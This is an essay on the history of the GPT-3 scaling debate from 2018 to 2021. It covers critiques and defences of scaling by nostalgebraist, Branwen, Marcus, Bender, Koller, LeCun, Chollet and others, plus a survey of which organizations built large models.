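"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also raised a more basic concern about the training objective, which gives every token equal weight, however little it matters. A useful assistant may need to pursue goals instead of just predicting text, and a model that has only read text has no experience of the physical world. The paper said that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would probably need other methods alongside it, such as learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning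 or training on images. GPT-3 had also read far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, two of the firmest believers in scaling, were among the paper's 31 authors, but it defended only the claims that loss falls predictably with scale and that task performance improves as loss falls. It came close to denying that scale alone would be enough for general intelligence.

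### "A disappointing paper"

Within days, nostalgebraist, who ran a chatbot built on GPT-2, posted *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, agreeing that larger models were better but arguing that the GPT-3 paper had shown little else. In this view, GPT-2 had been a real advance because people did not yet know what a much larger transformer could do, but other groups had since built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, so GPT-3, with 175 billion, only showed the same thing at a larger scale.

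nostalgebraist also thought few-shot prompting had little practical value. Researchers had created SuperGLUE because transformers had made an older set of tests too easy, yet GPT-3 scored far below the best fine-tuned systems on it and only slightly above BERT-Large, a 2018 model some 500 times smaller. In nostalgebraist's experience, a few days spent preparing labeled examples produced better results than anything achievable without them. Few-shot prompting saved those days but required time to find a good prompt and a vastly larger computer.

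It was also unclear what GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt. On SuperGLUE, the first example helped and the rest added little. For arithmetic, the researchers supplied 50 solved problems, though someone who can already add would not need that many to recognize the task. In the experiment that nostalgebraist found most remarkable, GPT-3 read the definition of an invented word and then used it in a sentence, but it made only five attempts, and the researchers did not score them.

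### Flat curves, noisy curves and jumps

nostalgebraist's most technical objection concerned the paper's final appendix, which charts every task for every model size. Loss fell smoothly as the models grew, but on many tasks the few-shot score had nearly leveled off well below the best fine-tuned system, or bounced around too much to reveal a trend. A commenter called dxu looked at the same charts and saw abilities arriving suddenly. The figures behind the charts allow a check.

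| Few-shot score (%) | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing names in news stories (ReCoRD) | 69.8 | 83.1 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| Questions in a teacher-student dialogue (QuAC) | 21.6 | 34.2 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 37.0 | 50.6 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
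| Whether a text commits its writer to a claim (CB) | 42.9 | 69.6 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 82.1 | 96.9 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 52.3 | 50.9 | 49.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 | 92.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 | |

On the dialogue questions, nostalgebraist was clearly right. At the rate of improvement across the three largest models, closing the remaining 30 points would take billions of times as many parameters. The science questions are a weaker example, since GPT-3's scores on them were still improving, though more slowly than before.

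dxu's best example is addition. With 2,000 problems per model, chance cannot explain a rise from 12% to 100%, and nostalgebraist accepted that this ability appeared only at large scale. The rise on sentence implication also looks real. But the CB scores come from only 56 questions, so a single answer is worth nearly 2 points and luck alone can easily shift a score by 6. nostalgebraist went back to the charts after reading dxu's list and concluded that several of the supposed jumps were noise of this kind.

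The underlying disagreement was about what a flat curve means. It might show that the design is unsuited to the task, so that more parameters will hardly help, or that the task needs a larger model before performance rises sharply, as addition did. Anyone who had seen results from only the six smallest models could have concluded that transformers cannot add. dxu argued, fairly, that nostalgebraist had assumed the pessimistic reading without evidence, but the charts contained no evidence for the optimistic reading of any particular task either.

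### Whether GPT-3 confirmed a prediction

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the most popular reply to the critique. He saw the GPT-3 paper as confirming the GPT-2 paper's prediction that enlarging the same design would bring more impressive and more general abilities. Another commenter said they had expected some hidden catch to stop such easy progress. After GPT-3, their confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from about 60% to 90%.

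nostalgebraist agreed that the prediction had been "previously untested" but considered it familiar, and said that the existing trend had already pointed to better scores, with fine-tuned models still ahead. dxu replied that this was too vague to count as foresight, since nobody had forecast the shape of the curves.

A confirmed prediction is stronger evidence when it could easily have failed. The forecast for loss was a specific number, and informed people expected it to fail. Gwern Branwen, for example, had thought the curves were already bending. But almost no result could have refuted a forecast of more impressive abilities. GPT-3 therefore gave strong support to the claim that loss falls predictably, and weaker support to the claim that task performance improves as loss falls.

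dxu also accused nostalgebraist of confusing how useful a result was with how informative it was. GPT-3 could be worse than a fine-tuned model at every practical job in 2020 and still show that few-shot prompting improved with size. For anyone deciding whether to build a larger model, the trend mattered more than the current score. nostalgebraist's answer was that the trend itself looked weak on too many tasks.

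In a later comment, nostalgebraist stood by most of the critique but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable, because it was valuable to learn what happened at such a scale. nostalgebraist had also assumed that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting only as a demonstration, and reported being "blindsided" when the company began offering GPT-3 as a service that people would control through written prompts.

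### Why larger models might still disappoint

nostalgebraist set out a fuller argument in an unfinished essay written in July 2021 and published that November, nost (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you*. The essay accepts much of the case for scaling. Loss would keep falling, perhaps all the way to its floor, and a model that predicted text perfectly would have most human abilities. What nost doubted was that models became more intelligent quickly enough for the next affordable increase in size to matter. The main evidence that they did was the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and nost thought researchers had measured it badly.

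Prompting can hide a language model's abilities. Fine-tuning directly rewards right answers, but a prompted model simply continues the text, and because it was trained on writing that contains mistakes, a plausible continuation may be a wrong answer. Prompting can also exaggerate the benefit of size, because a larger model is better at inferring what the prompt's writer wants, and the score does not separate this from skill at the task.

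According to nost, a blogger called janus found that in many of GPT-3's zero-shot failures at translating from French, the model had returned a blank line or more French rather than a bad translation. Adding examples to the prompt raised the score largely by making clear that the user wanted a translation, which GPT-3 could already produce.

GPT-3 only matched the far smaller BERT-Large on many tests. Either it could do much more than few-shot prompting revealed, or nearly all of its extra parameters had been wasted. nostalgebraist thought that prompting could not settle which. A note added to the essay before publication partly corrects this, because a method from March 2021 had tuned the prompt automatically and brought GPT-style models level with BERT models of similar size.

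nost's own impression was that scale mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The chatbot had moved through four models, from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters, and each step was barely noticeable, though the bot did seem a little smarter by the end. GPT-3 could write convincingly for longer, but when it failed, it failed as badly as the small models. In one sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film has Dumbledore die and then appear in the hospital wing, and it ends as a cheerful film review. nost expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", able to automate routine writing but not intelligent in any way that GPT-3 was not.

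This impression came from a careful reader of tens of thousands of samples, but the bot never used a model larger than 6.1 billion parameters, and the sharpest jumps in OpenAI's results came above that size. Another note added to the essay concedes that in early results from BIG-Bench, a large set of new tests, performance on some tasks improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

### What users found and the benchmarks missed

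Branwen also thought the benchmark scores revealed little about GPT-3, but drew the opposite conclusion. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that GPT-3 was a leap in quality that the scores did not reflect. On Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, a new record, but nobody could have guessed from that number that GPT-3 would write original jokes or a mostly working programming tutorial. Branwen advised readers to look at samples of its writing.

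Branwen read 50 to 100 poems generated by the largest GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, but only three to five from GPT-3 with a good prompt. This rough measure of the improvement, which nost quotes, depends on one reader's taste and on the effort put into the prompt. nost objected that it also did not distinguish between kinds of failure, just as a student who understands half the material can get the same test mark as one who answers at random half the time.

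OpenAI's paper did test free writing to some extent, in its experiment with news articles. But the wider complaint had some support from the AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, which reported in March 2021 that language systems were improving so quickly that they had begun to outpace the tests. Its example was SuperGLUE, where systems other than GPT-3 had reached human level.

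Branwen's more important argument was that a model's wrong answers don't prove it lacks an ability, because the prompt may have caused them. Correct answers to many versions of a question do show that it has the ability. Branwen pointed out that GPT-3 became markedly better at five-digit addition when users put commas in the numbers, because of how it divides text into tokens.

The test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences is an even clearer case. OpenAI had tried several phrasings without getting a strong result, and nostalgebraist listed the task among those where scaling had stalled. According to a comment under the critique, a user named Matt Brockman later closed half the gap by rewriting the prompt, without fine-tuning, so the flat curve was at least partly due to poor prompts.

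This weakens any list of GPT-3's mistakes, such as the one Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published in August 2020, as evidence of what the model could not do. But it doesn't show that the model has every ability a test fails to find. Blaming the prompt for every failure makes it impossible to refute the claim that the model has an ability. And an ability that appears only after an expert spends hours wording the prompt is of limited use to most people.

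### Checking the "halved" loss

*The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and asks what further abilities might emerge if the loss fell by a third or a half again. The two figures appear to be in different units. Branwen derived the first from GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10. The logarithm of 10 is 3.32 in base 2, which gives bits, and 2.30 in the natural base, which gives nats. The second figure comes from the curve that OpenAI fitted to its models,

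L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

where C is training compute, 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. The earlier compute law from Kaplan and colleagues, which is in nats, gives 1.76 for the same compute, so 1.73 is almost certainly in nats too.

Measured in the same units, the loss fell about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different collections of text.

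The correction barely weakens Branwen's argument and may even strengthen it. Branwen calculated that a thousand times more compute would reduce the loss to about 1.24, a fall of 28%. This is much less than a halving, but slightly more than the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that earlier fall of about a quarter was enough to bring arithmetic and few-shot prompting, another of similar size might bring considerably more capabilities.

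Branwen made a similar mistake in estimating that matching human prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Branwen guessed, mainly by comparing perplexities, that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, and so halved GPT-3's loss of 1.73 to estimate the human loss. But halving a perplexity subtracts only 0.69 nats from the loss, which gives 1.04. Reaching that loss on the same curve would take about 40,000 times the compute. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 50, though neither is very reliable because nobody had measured human performance on this text.

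### Opinion from May to December

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post. Branwen wrote that it met with "remarkably little interest from researchers" and little public discussion beyond snide dismissals. nostalgebraist, writing in the first days after the release, expected hype and adopted a critical tone to head it off.

The hype about GPT-3 began after OpenAI gave a limited number of users access through an online interface. By July, these users were sharing demonstrations of the model writing code for web pages and operating a browser. On July 19, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 still had serious weaknesses.

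Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, later recalled that the GPT-3 paper itself changed his view of the field. He said that around 2011 he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times larger, because progress depended on better algorithms, whereas GPT-3 improved at many practical tasks simply by getting larger. Later events may have sharpened this recollection.

That December, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave Brown and colleagues an Outstanding Paper award. The award is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers generally found GPT-3 disappointing. Branwen complained more narrowly of silence and scorn, and the award does not refute that as a description of May and June, because a small committee made the choice six months later, after the demonstrations. A paper can also win for careful experiments even if the judges doubt that scale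 leads to general intelligence.

Opinion was divided in the first weeks. On LessWrong, a forum whose members had long taken advanced AI seriously, nostalgebraist's critique drew an unusual number of downvotes, while Kokotajlo's defense of the paper rose to the top. Despite the praise for GPT-3, Branwen noted in late October that no other laboratory had yet produced a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG, which was a tenth the size of GPT-3.

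## Objections about meaning, reasoning and harm, 2018 to 2021

Better tests could have settled much of the dispute between nostalgebraist and Gwern Branwen over what GPT-3 could do. Other critics raised objections that higher scores would not have answered. Some thought a network trained on text lacks something that more text cannot supply. Others thought laboratories were doing harm by building such models, however well they worked.

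### Marcus on the limits of deep learning

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten concerns about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Among them were that the networks need enormous numbers of examples, often fail when a situation changes slightly, and do not distinguish causes from correlations. Marcus thought that deep learning might be approaching a wall. He opened the paper with a December 2017 remark by François Chollet of Google that the method had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. The scaling curves that Baidu published that same month do show diminishing returns, as any power law must, but they show no point at which improvement stopped.

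Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. But data are always finite, so a network has to handle cases unlike those it has seen. He thought networks could interpolate between familiar examples but not extrapolate beyond them, and illustrated this with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks copied some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number. For example, they turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). Adding more units or more layers did not help.

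The experiment shows that a bigger network cannot make up for a gap in its training data. But more varied data would have closed this gap, since the network could have learned from a few odd numbers that the last digit can be 1. In 2018, nobody knew how often a model trained on much of the web would encounter something as unfamiliar as odd numbers were to these networks.

Marcus denied that scale alone leads to general intelligence. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many and combine it with symbolic AI, which uses programs that manipulate explicit rules and variables. By describing a "wall", he also suggested that task performance would stop improving, but he did not say when or at what level.

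Marcus's remarks about particular abilities were easier to check. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition, as a person does who hears that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 and can use the word at once. Two years later, in a small OpenAI trial, GPT-3 used invented words after being given their definitions. Marcus also proposed several harder tests, including eighth-grade science questions, open-ended questions about any video, and building furniture from instructions, and said that no single test would be enough. In September 2019 the Allen Institute for AI reported that its Aristo system, which relied heavily on pretrained language models, had scored above 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade science exam.

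### Grape juice and a table saw

In February 2020 Marcus wrote that GPT-2's knowledge was impressive but spotty, and "never reliable". He had given it everyday questions, such as where his clothes were if he had left them at the dry cleaner's and not picked them up yet. A user of the LessWrong forum later tried Marcus's GPT-2 examples on GPT-3 and reported in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* that it handled them all well. The user's prompt introduced the model as the physicist Stephen Hawking and described him as a very smart man who answers correctly.

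Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, then tested GPT-3 for MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) printed six failures. In one, the narrator absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's answer was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. The laundry question got the reply "I have a lot of clothes."

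The full log, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), lists 157 tests of about 80 prompts. Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two settings, one that always chose the most likely continuation and one that allowed some randomness. Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be hard. They had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably, without recording how many. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless".

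The log records a success at the other setting for two of the six failures in the magazine. One was the table problem, where the successful answer was to take the table apart. This selection matters a great deal for estimating how often GPT-3 was right, but less for the claim that nobody could trust it, because a modest number of failures on simple questions is enough to support that claim.

### Replies and retests

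The main reply was that GPT-3 continues text, and the grape juice prompt reads like the start of a story about a poisoning. In one run, the model added a moral about making sure you know what you are drinking. When bleach replaced grape juice in the passage, the narrator ended up in the hospital, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success.

They had anticipated this reply. They got the right answer about grape juice themselves by first explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, then offering two options. But a user cannot know in advance which wording will work, and one who must already know the answer to recognize a good prompt gains little from the model.

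Enthusiasts selected their evidence too. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that it was easy to undo a bad answer and keep trying until a good one came up.

In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander, who had defended GPT-2, described a cycle in which a critic finds a task that supposedly requires true intelligence, a bigger model performs it, and the critic finds another. He gave six of the failed prompts to the then-current version of GPT-3, which got four right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020, but the 2022 version answered five. Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set. A year later, *GPT-4 solves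 Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested OpenAI's next model.

| Test | Prompts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus and Davis, GPT-3, 2020 | 157 runs, after dropping prompts that AI Dungeon handled well | 45% success, 45% failure, 10% flawed |
| Alexander, newer GPT-3, 2022 | 6 that had failed in 2020 | 4 right, 1 questionable, 1 wrong |
| Davis and Marcus, newer GPT-3, 2022 | 80, nearly the whole set | 50% success, 40% failure, 10% flawed |
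| *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4, 2023 | 15 that GPT-3 had failed | all right |

With so few prompts, chance could easily produce a rise from 45% to 50%, and could also hide a much larger improvement. The grading was also strict. One answer about soup without a spoon failed only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. Davis and Marcus acknowledged that the newer model's mistakes were subtler and less bizarre, which their tally could not measure.

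Neither 2022 retest isolates the effect of scale, because OpenAI had changed GPT-3 mainly by training it further to follow instructions. There was also a suspicion that OpenAI had been correcting published failures by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reported that GPT-3 now gave the same sensible answer every time to a question it had once answered with varied nonsense. If OpenAI had made such corrections, success on old prompts would be weak evidence of the model's abilities.

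Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away, in a passage Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus also denied having said that the failures prove statistical AI is a dead end. He therefore still denied that scale alone leads to general intelligence, and partly denied that task performance follows from lower loss, since he doubted that performance would become reliable. Each prompt was a checkable test, and later models passed many of them. The expectation that critics will always find new failures is much harder to check, because doing so would require a random sample of everyday questions and a pass mark agreed in advance.

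### The octopus

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made an argument that applies to a language model of any size. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, meaning the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which links those forms to something outside language. They write meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

On this definition, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. For example, a person who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to a real window.

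In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can keep up small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends the kind of praise that B used to send. A may accept this reply, but only because A supplies its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus cannot help.

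The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it.
2. A language model trains only on form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover that relation.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

Bender and Koller's argument depends almost entirely on the premise that form contains too little information for a system to learn meaning from it. They support this premise partly with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard a live speaker but not when they heard recordings. Studies of how children learn are weak evidence about a system that reads hundreds of billions of words. Bender and Koller also argue that, because people keep having new things to say, the octopus in their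 thought experiment would have to memorize infinitely many replies if it did not understand meaning. But a learner can generalize instead of memorizing, as GPT-3 seems to have done with addition.

Bender and Koller argued that a model that has seen only Java programs cannot learn to run one, because nothing in the code shows what it does. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get some meaning from these, provided that its developer had equipped it to recognize them. Ordinary web pages contain similar pairings, such as translations, worked sums, and questions with answers. The argument is strongest for pure form, meaning text without such pairings, but no large language model was trained only on that. Whether a model can learn to use the pairings has to be tested by experiment.

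*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, sets out two further replies. The first is that if the test requires only the right words, it is unclear why a good enough learner could not find the rule that produces them. The second is that a model's mistakes may show that it is doing a different task from the one being tested. For example, when asked for the next word after "A robin is not a", Google's BERT ranked "robin" and "bird" highest. BERT had learned which words tend to appear in text and had not been trained to prefer true statements.

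The essay also defends Bender and Koller. With some effort, Branwen got sensible advice about the bear from GPT-3, but Bender and Koller had meant the bear to illustrate what the octopus lacks and never offered it as a test. Their general claim is only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose the model. This claim is very hard to refute, since a model can pass any number of tests and still fail the next. They treat translation similarly. They grant that accurate translation by models trained without paired texts would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest this might only show that translation does not require understanding.

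In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and none of its five continuations gave eight. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model, but Gwern Branwen found that GPT-3 answered their arithmetic prompts correctly.

Bender and Koller deny that scaling up language models leads to general intelligence, if general intelligence includes understanding language as people do. They accept that task performance was rising quickly and that such models might form part of a complete solution. The psychologist Steven Pinker later took a similar view in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, but held that the main purpose of language is to express and perceive intentions. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to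 answer email or write legal briefs, though people soon began using language models for such tasks.

### LeCun and Chollet

Nabla, a French healthcare company, tested GPT-3 on medical tasks, and in one exchange the model encouraged a pretend patient to commit suicide. Yann LeCun responded with a post that compared scaling up language models to flying airplanes to the moon. He wrote that GPT-3's knowledge was shallow because it came from the statistics of text and had no connection to the reality behind it. He thought that systems built for answering questions or holding conversations did those jobs better. Specialized systems did beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks in OpenAI's own paper.

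LeCun denied that scaling text models alone would produce general intelligence, but he did not name a test they would fail or a date by which progress would stop. He did not object to large networks or to learning by prediction. He had been working on networks that learn by predicting the next frames of a video, which, like predicting text, needs no labels.

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (November 2019), Chollet criticized the way researchers measured progress. He argued that a developer can "buy" skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, so the resulting score reflects what the developer supplied as much as any ability of the system. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. By this definition, a student who masters a type of problem after 10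 examples is far more intelligent than one who needs 10 million, even though both end up with the same skill.

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so in his view a higher score from a larger model trained on more data is no evidence of more intelligence. He could accept that task performance rises with scale and still deny that this leads to general intelligence. The argument is weaker as advice about what to build, because a company that wants documents translated has little reason to care how efficiently its system learned French. Few-shot prompting also complicates the argument. GPT-3 learned from examples in its prompt better than smaller models did, so scale might improve learning efficiency to some extent too.

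Chollet also built a test of his view, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, using only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so nobody could train on them. He wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the test. The winner of a 2020 public competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten rules.

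### A workshop in October 2020

Researchers who met on October 14, 2020, to discuss GPT-3 disagreed about much of this. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the workshop, whose participants came from OpenAI and from Stanford and other universities, and worked in fields including linguistics, philosophy and political science. The summary doesn't identify speakers, and two of its four writers had worked on it while at OpenAI, so it shows a range of opinion but not how common each view was.

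One participant compared the steady improvement with scale to a law of physics, and several expected it to continue well beyond GPT-3. Some would credit a model with understanding only if it had intentions or could respond to requests in the real world. Others set a lower standard, such as not being confused by inputs that would never fool a person, but GPT-3 still didn't meet it. Some thought language models were bound to rely on accidental correlations. Another participant replied that a large enough body of text contains natural experiments, like those economists use to infer causes. Someone else doubted that understanding mattered much, since a man who spoke no French had won the French Scrabble championship. One participant called GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system for which general intelligence was not a stupid question to raise.

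Tamkin and colleagues listed as open questions whether scaling would produce causal reasoning and common sense, and what its limits were. Some participants thought automated disinformation would be far cheaper than paying people to write it, while others expected human labor to remain competitive. The participants also discussed ways to reduce racial, gender and religious bias in GPT-3's output, including filtering and human feedback, but considered none a complete solution.

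### "Stochastic parrots"

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", published in March 2021 by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, was mainly about harm. The paper describes a stochastic parrot as a system that strings words together according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left after a dispute over the paper. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her.

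"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly about the harms of large language models and who suffers them, though its title sounds like a claim about what the models can do. Bender, Gebru and colleagues used Strubell and colleagues' estimates of energy use, and asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may submerge, to suffer the environmental effects of English models when nobody was building comparable models in their language.

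They also argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training pages from links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men and a similar share were under 30. Filters that remove pages containing certain sexual words can also remove what gay and transgender people write about themselves. Such problems are harder to find in a collection too large to document.

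Their argument about misplaced trust builds on the octopus thought experiment. Readers assume that fluent text has a meaning behind it, so they miss its errors. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". More fluent models would make this danger worse, so the argument is stronger if scaling succeeds.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues mainly argued that the gains from larger models did not justify the drawbacks, including those that fell on other people. They wrote far less about the benefits, which a full comparison would need. For the reasons Bender and Koller had given, they also doubted that better benchmark scores meant progress toward understanding. Other researchers could measure the energy use and the bias, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues did not predict that loss would stop falling or that scores would stop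 rising.

### Bowman on the cost of understatement

In October 2021 Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, argued in "When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution" that some researchers were understating the abilities of language models in trying to correct hype, often by citing failures of old systems as if they applied to new ones. He agreed that hype was a problem.

In a leading example from 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages that 16 question-answering systems had to read, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus cited the result in January 2018, when it was current. Others were still citing it years later, although the systems it tested were older than BERT and newer ones did much better.

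Bowman argued that such understatement could cost researchers their credibility and leave the public and governments unprepared for systems that worked. Understatement also matters for the harms that Bender, Gebru and colleagues described, because a model that can write persuasive propaganda is more dangerous than one that cannot. Bowman's point was that evidence of failure quickly went out of date, and he did not defend the claim that scale alone leads to general intelligence. Bender and Koller had run their arithmetic prompt in December 2019, on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, OpenAI had published GPT-3's results on addition.

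## Which organizations bet on scale and which held back, 2017 to 2021

In 2020 Gwern Branwen accused OpenAI's two strongest rivals of underestimating language models, a mistake that risked misdirecting their research budgets. Google Brain, then Google's best-known AI research group, and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had the hardware, money and people to build a model like GPT-3. According to Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, they lacked the conviction that it would work. Branwen inferred this because machine learning researchers scorned scaling on Twitter and because, five months after GPT-3, nobody else had published a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters.

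Court documents, interviews and later research now allow a better test of Branwen's claim. It fits Google Brain as an organization, but not some of its leading researchers. For DeepMind, the claim was becoming outdated when Branwen wrote it.

### The models

Parameter counts are comparable only between models of similar design. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called "experts", and sends each token through only one or two of them. It can therefore have far more parameters than a dense model for the same training compute.

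| Date | Organization | Model | Parameters (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 |
| August 2019 | Nvidia | Megatron-LM | 8.3 |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 |
| January 2020 | Google | Meena | 2.6 |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 |
| April 2020 | Facebook | Blender | 9.4 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 |
| June 2020 | Google | GShard | 600 (mixture of experts) |
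| January 2021 | Google | Switch Transformer | 1,600 (mixture of experts) |
| April 2021 | Huawei (China) | PanGu-α | 200 |
| May 2021 | Google | LaMDA | 137 |
| May 2021 | Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA | 204 |
| June 2021 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Wu Dao 2.0 | 1,750 (mixture of experts) |
| June 2021 | EleutherAI | GPT-J | 6 |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 |
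| October 2021 | Inspur (China) | Yuan 1.0 | 245 |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | research model | 52 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher | 280 |
| December 2021 | Baidu (China) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 |

For eleven months after GPT-3, no other organization published a dense model larger than Turing-NLG. Nine such models then appeared before the end of 2021.

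### OpenAI

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and began scaling up to GPT-3, and later led Google's work on large language models. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a Latent Space podcast transcript, he recalls that OpenAI needed a better reason to exist than being a smaller Google Brain. At most laboratories, a few colleagues would choose a problem and write a paper together. OpenAI's leaders instead picked a few large results to pursue and concentrated people and computers on them, without caring whether the methods were new. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, kept telling colleagues that data centers would one day cover the world. Luan says they believed in this approach, but it became clear that they had to take it only once results came in.

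Some of those results came from Dota 2, a team battle video game that OpenAI trained a program to play by reinforcement learning. In an interview that Branwen quotes, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba recalled that people had given existing methods no chance. The team looked into several alternatives and was surprised that the existing methods worked extremely well at a large enough scale.

The project also showed how much computing OpenAI would need. In June 2017 Elon Musk, then its co-chair, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A nonprofit funded by donations could not afford that much computing on its own. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but limited their returns.

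Branwen attributed this change of corporate form to OpenAI's belief in scale, since it had no rich parent to pay for larger models. Branwen also pointed out that OpenAI had little to lose. It could never have beaten DeepMind by using DeepMind's methods, so if scaling failed, it would be the minor laboratory it would have been anyway. Dario Amodei recalls giving scaling about even odds in 2019. Those odds could justify risking a small laboratory's future on scaling, while the head of a large and successful one might reasonably have preferred to fund several approaches. OpenAI's choice therefore does not prove that its leaders understood the evidence better than everyone else.

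### Microsoft and Nvidia

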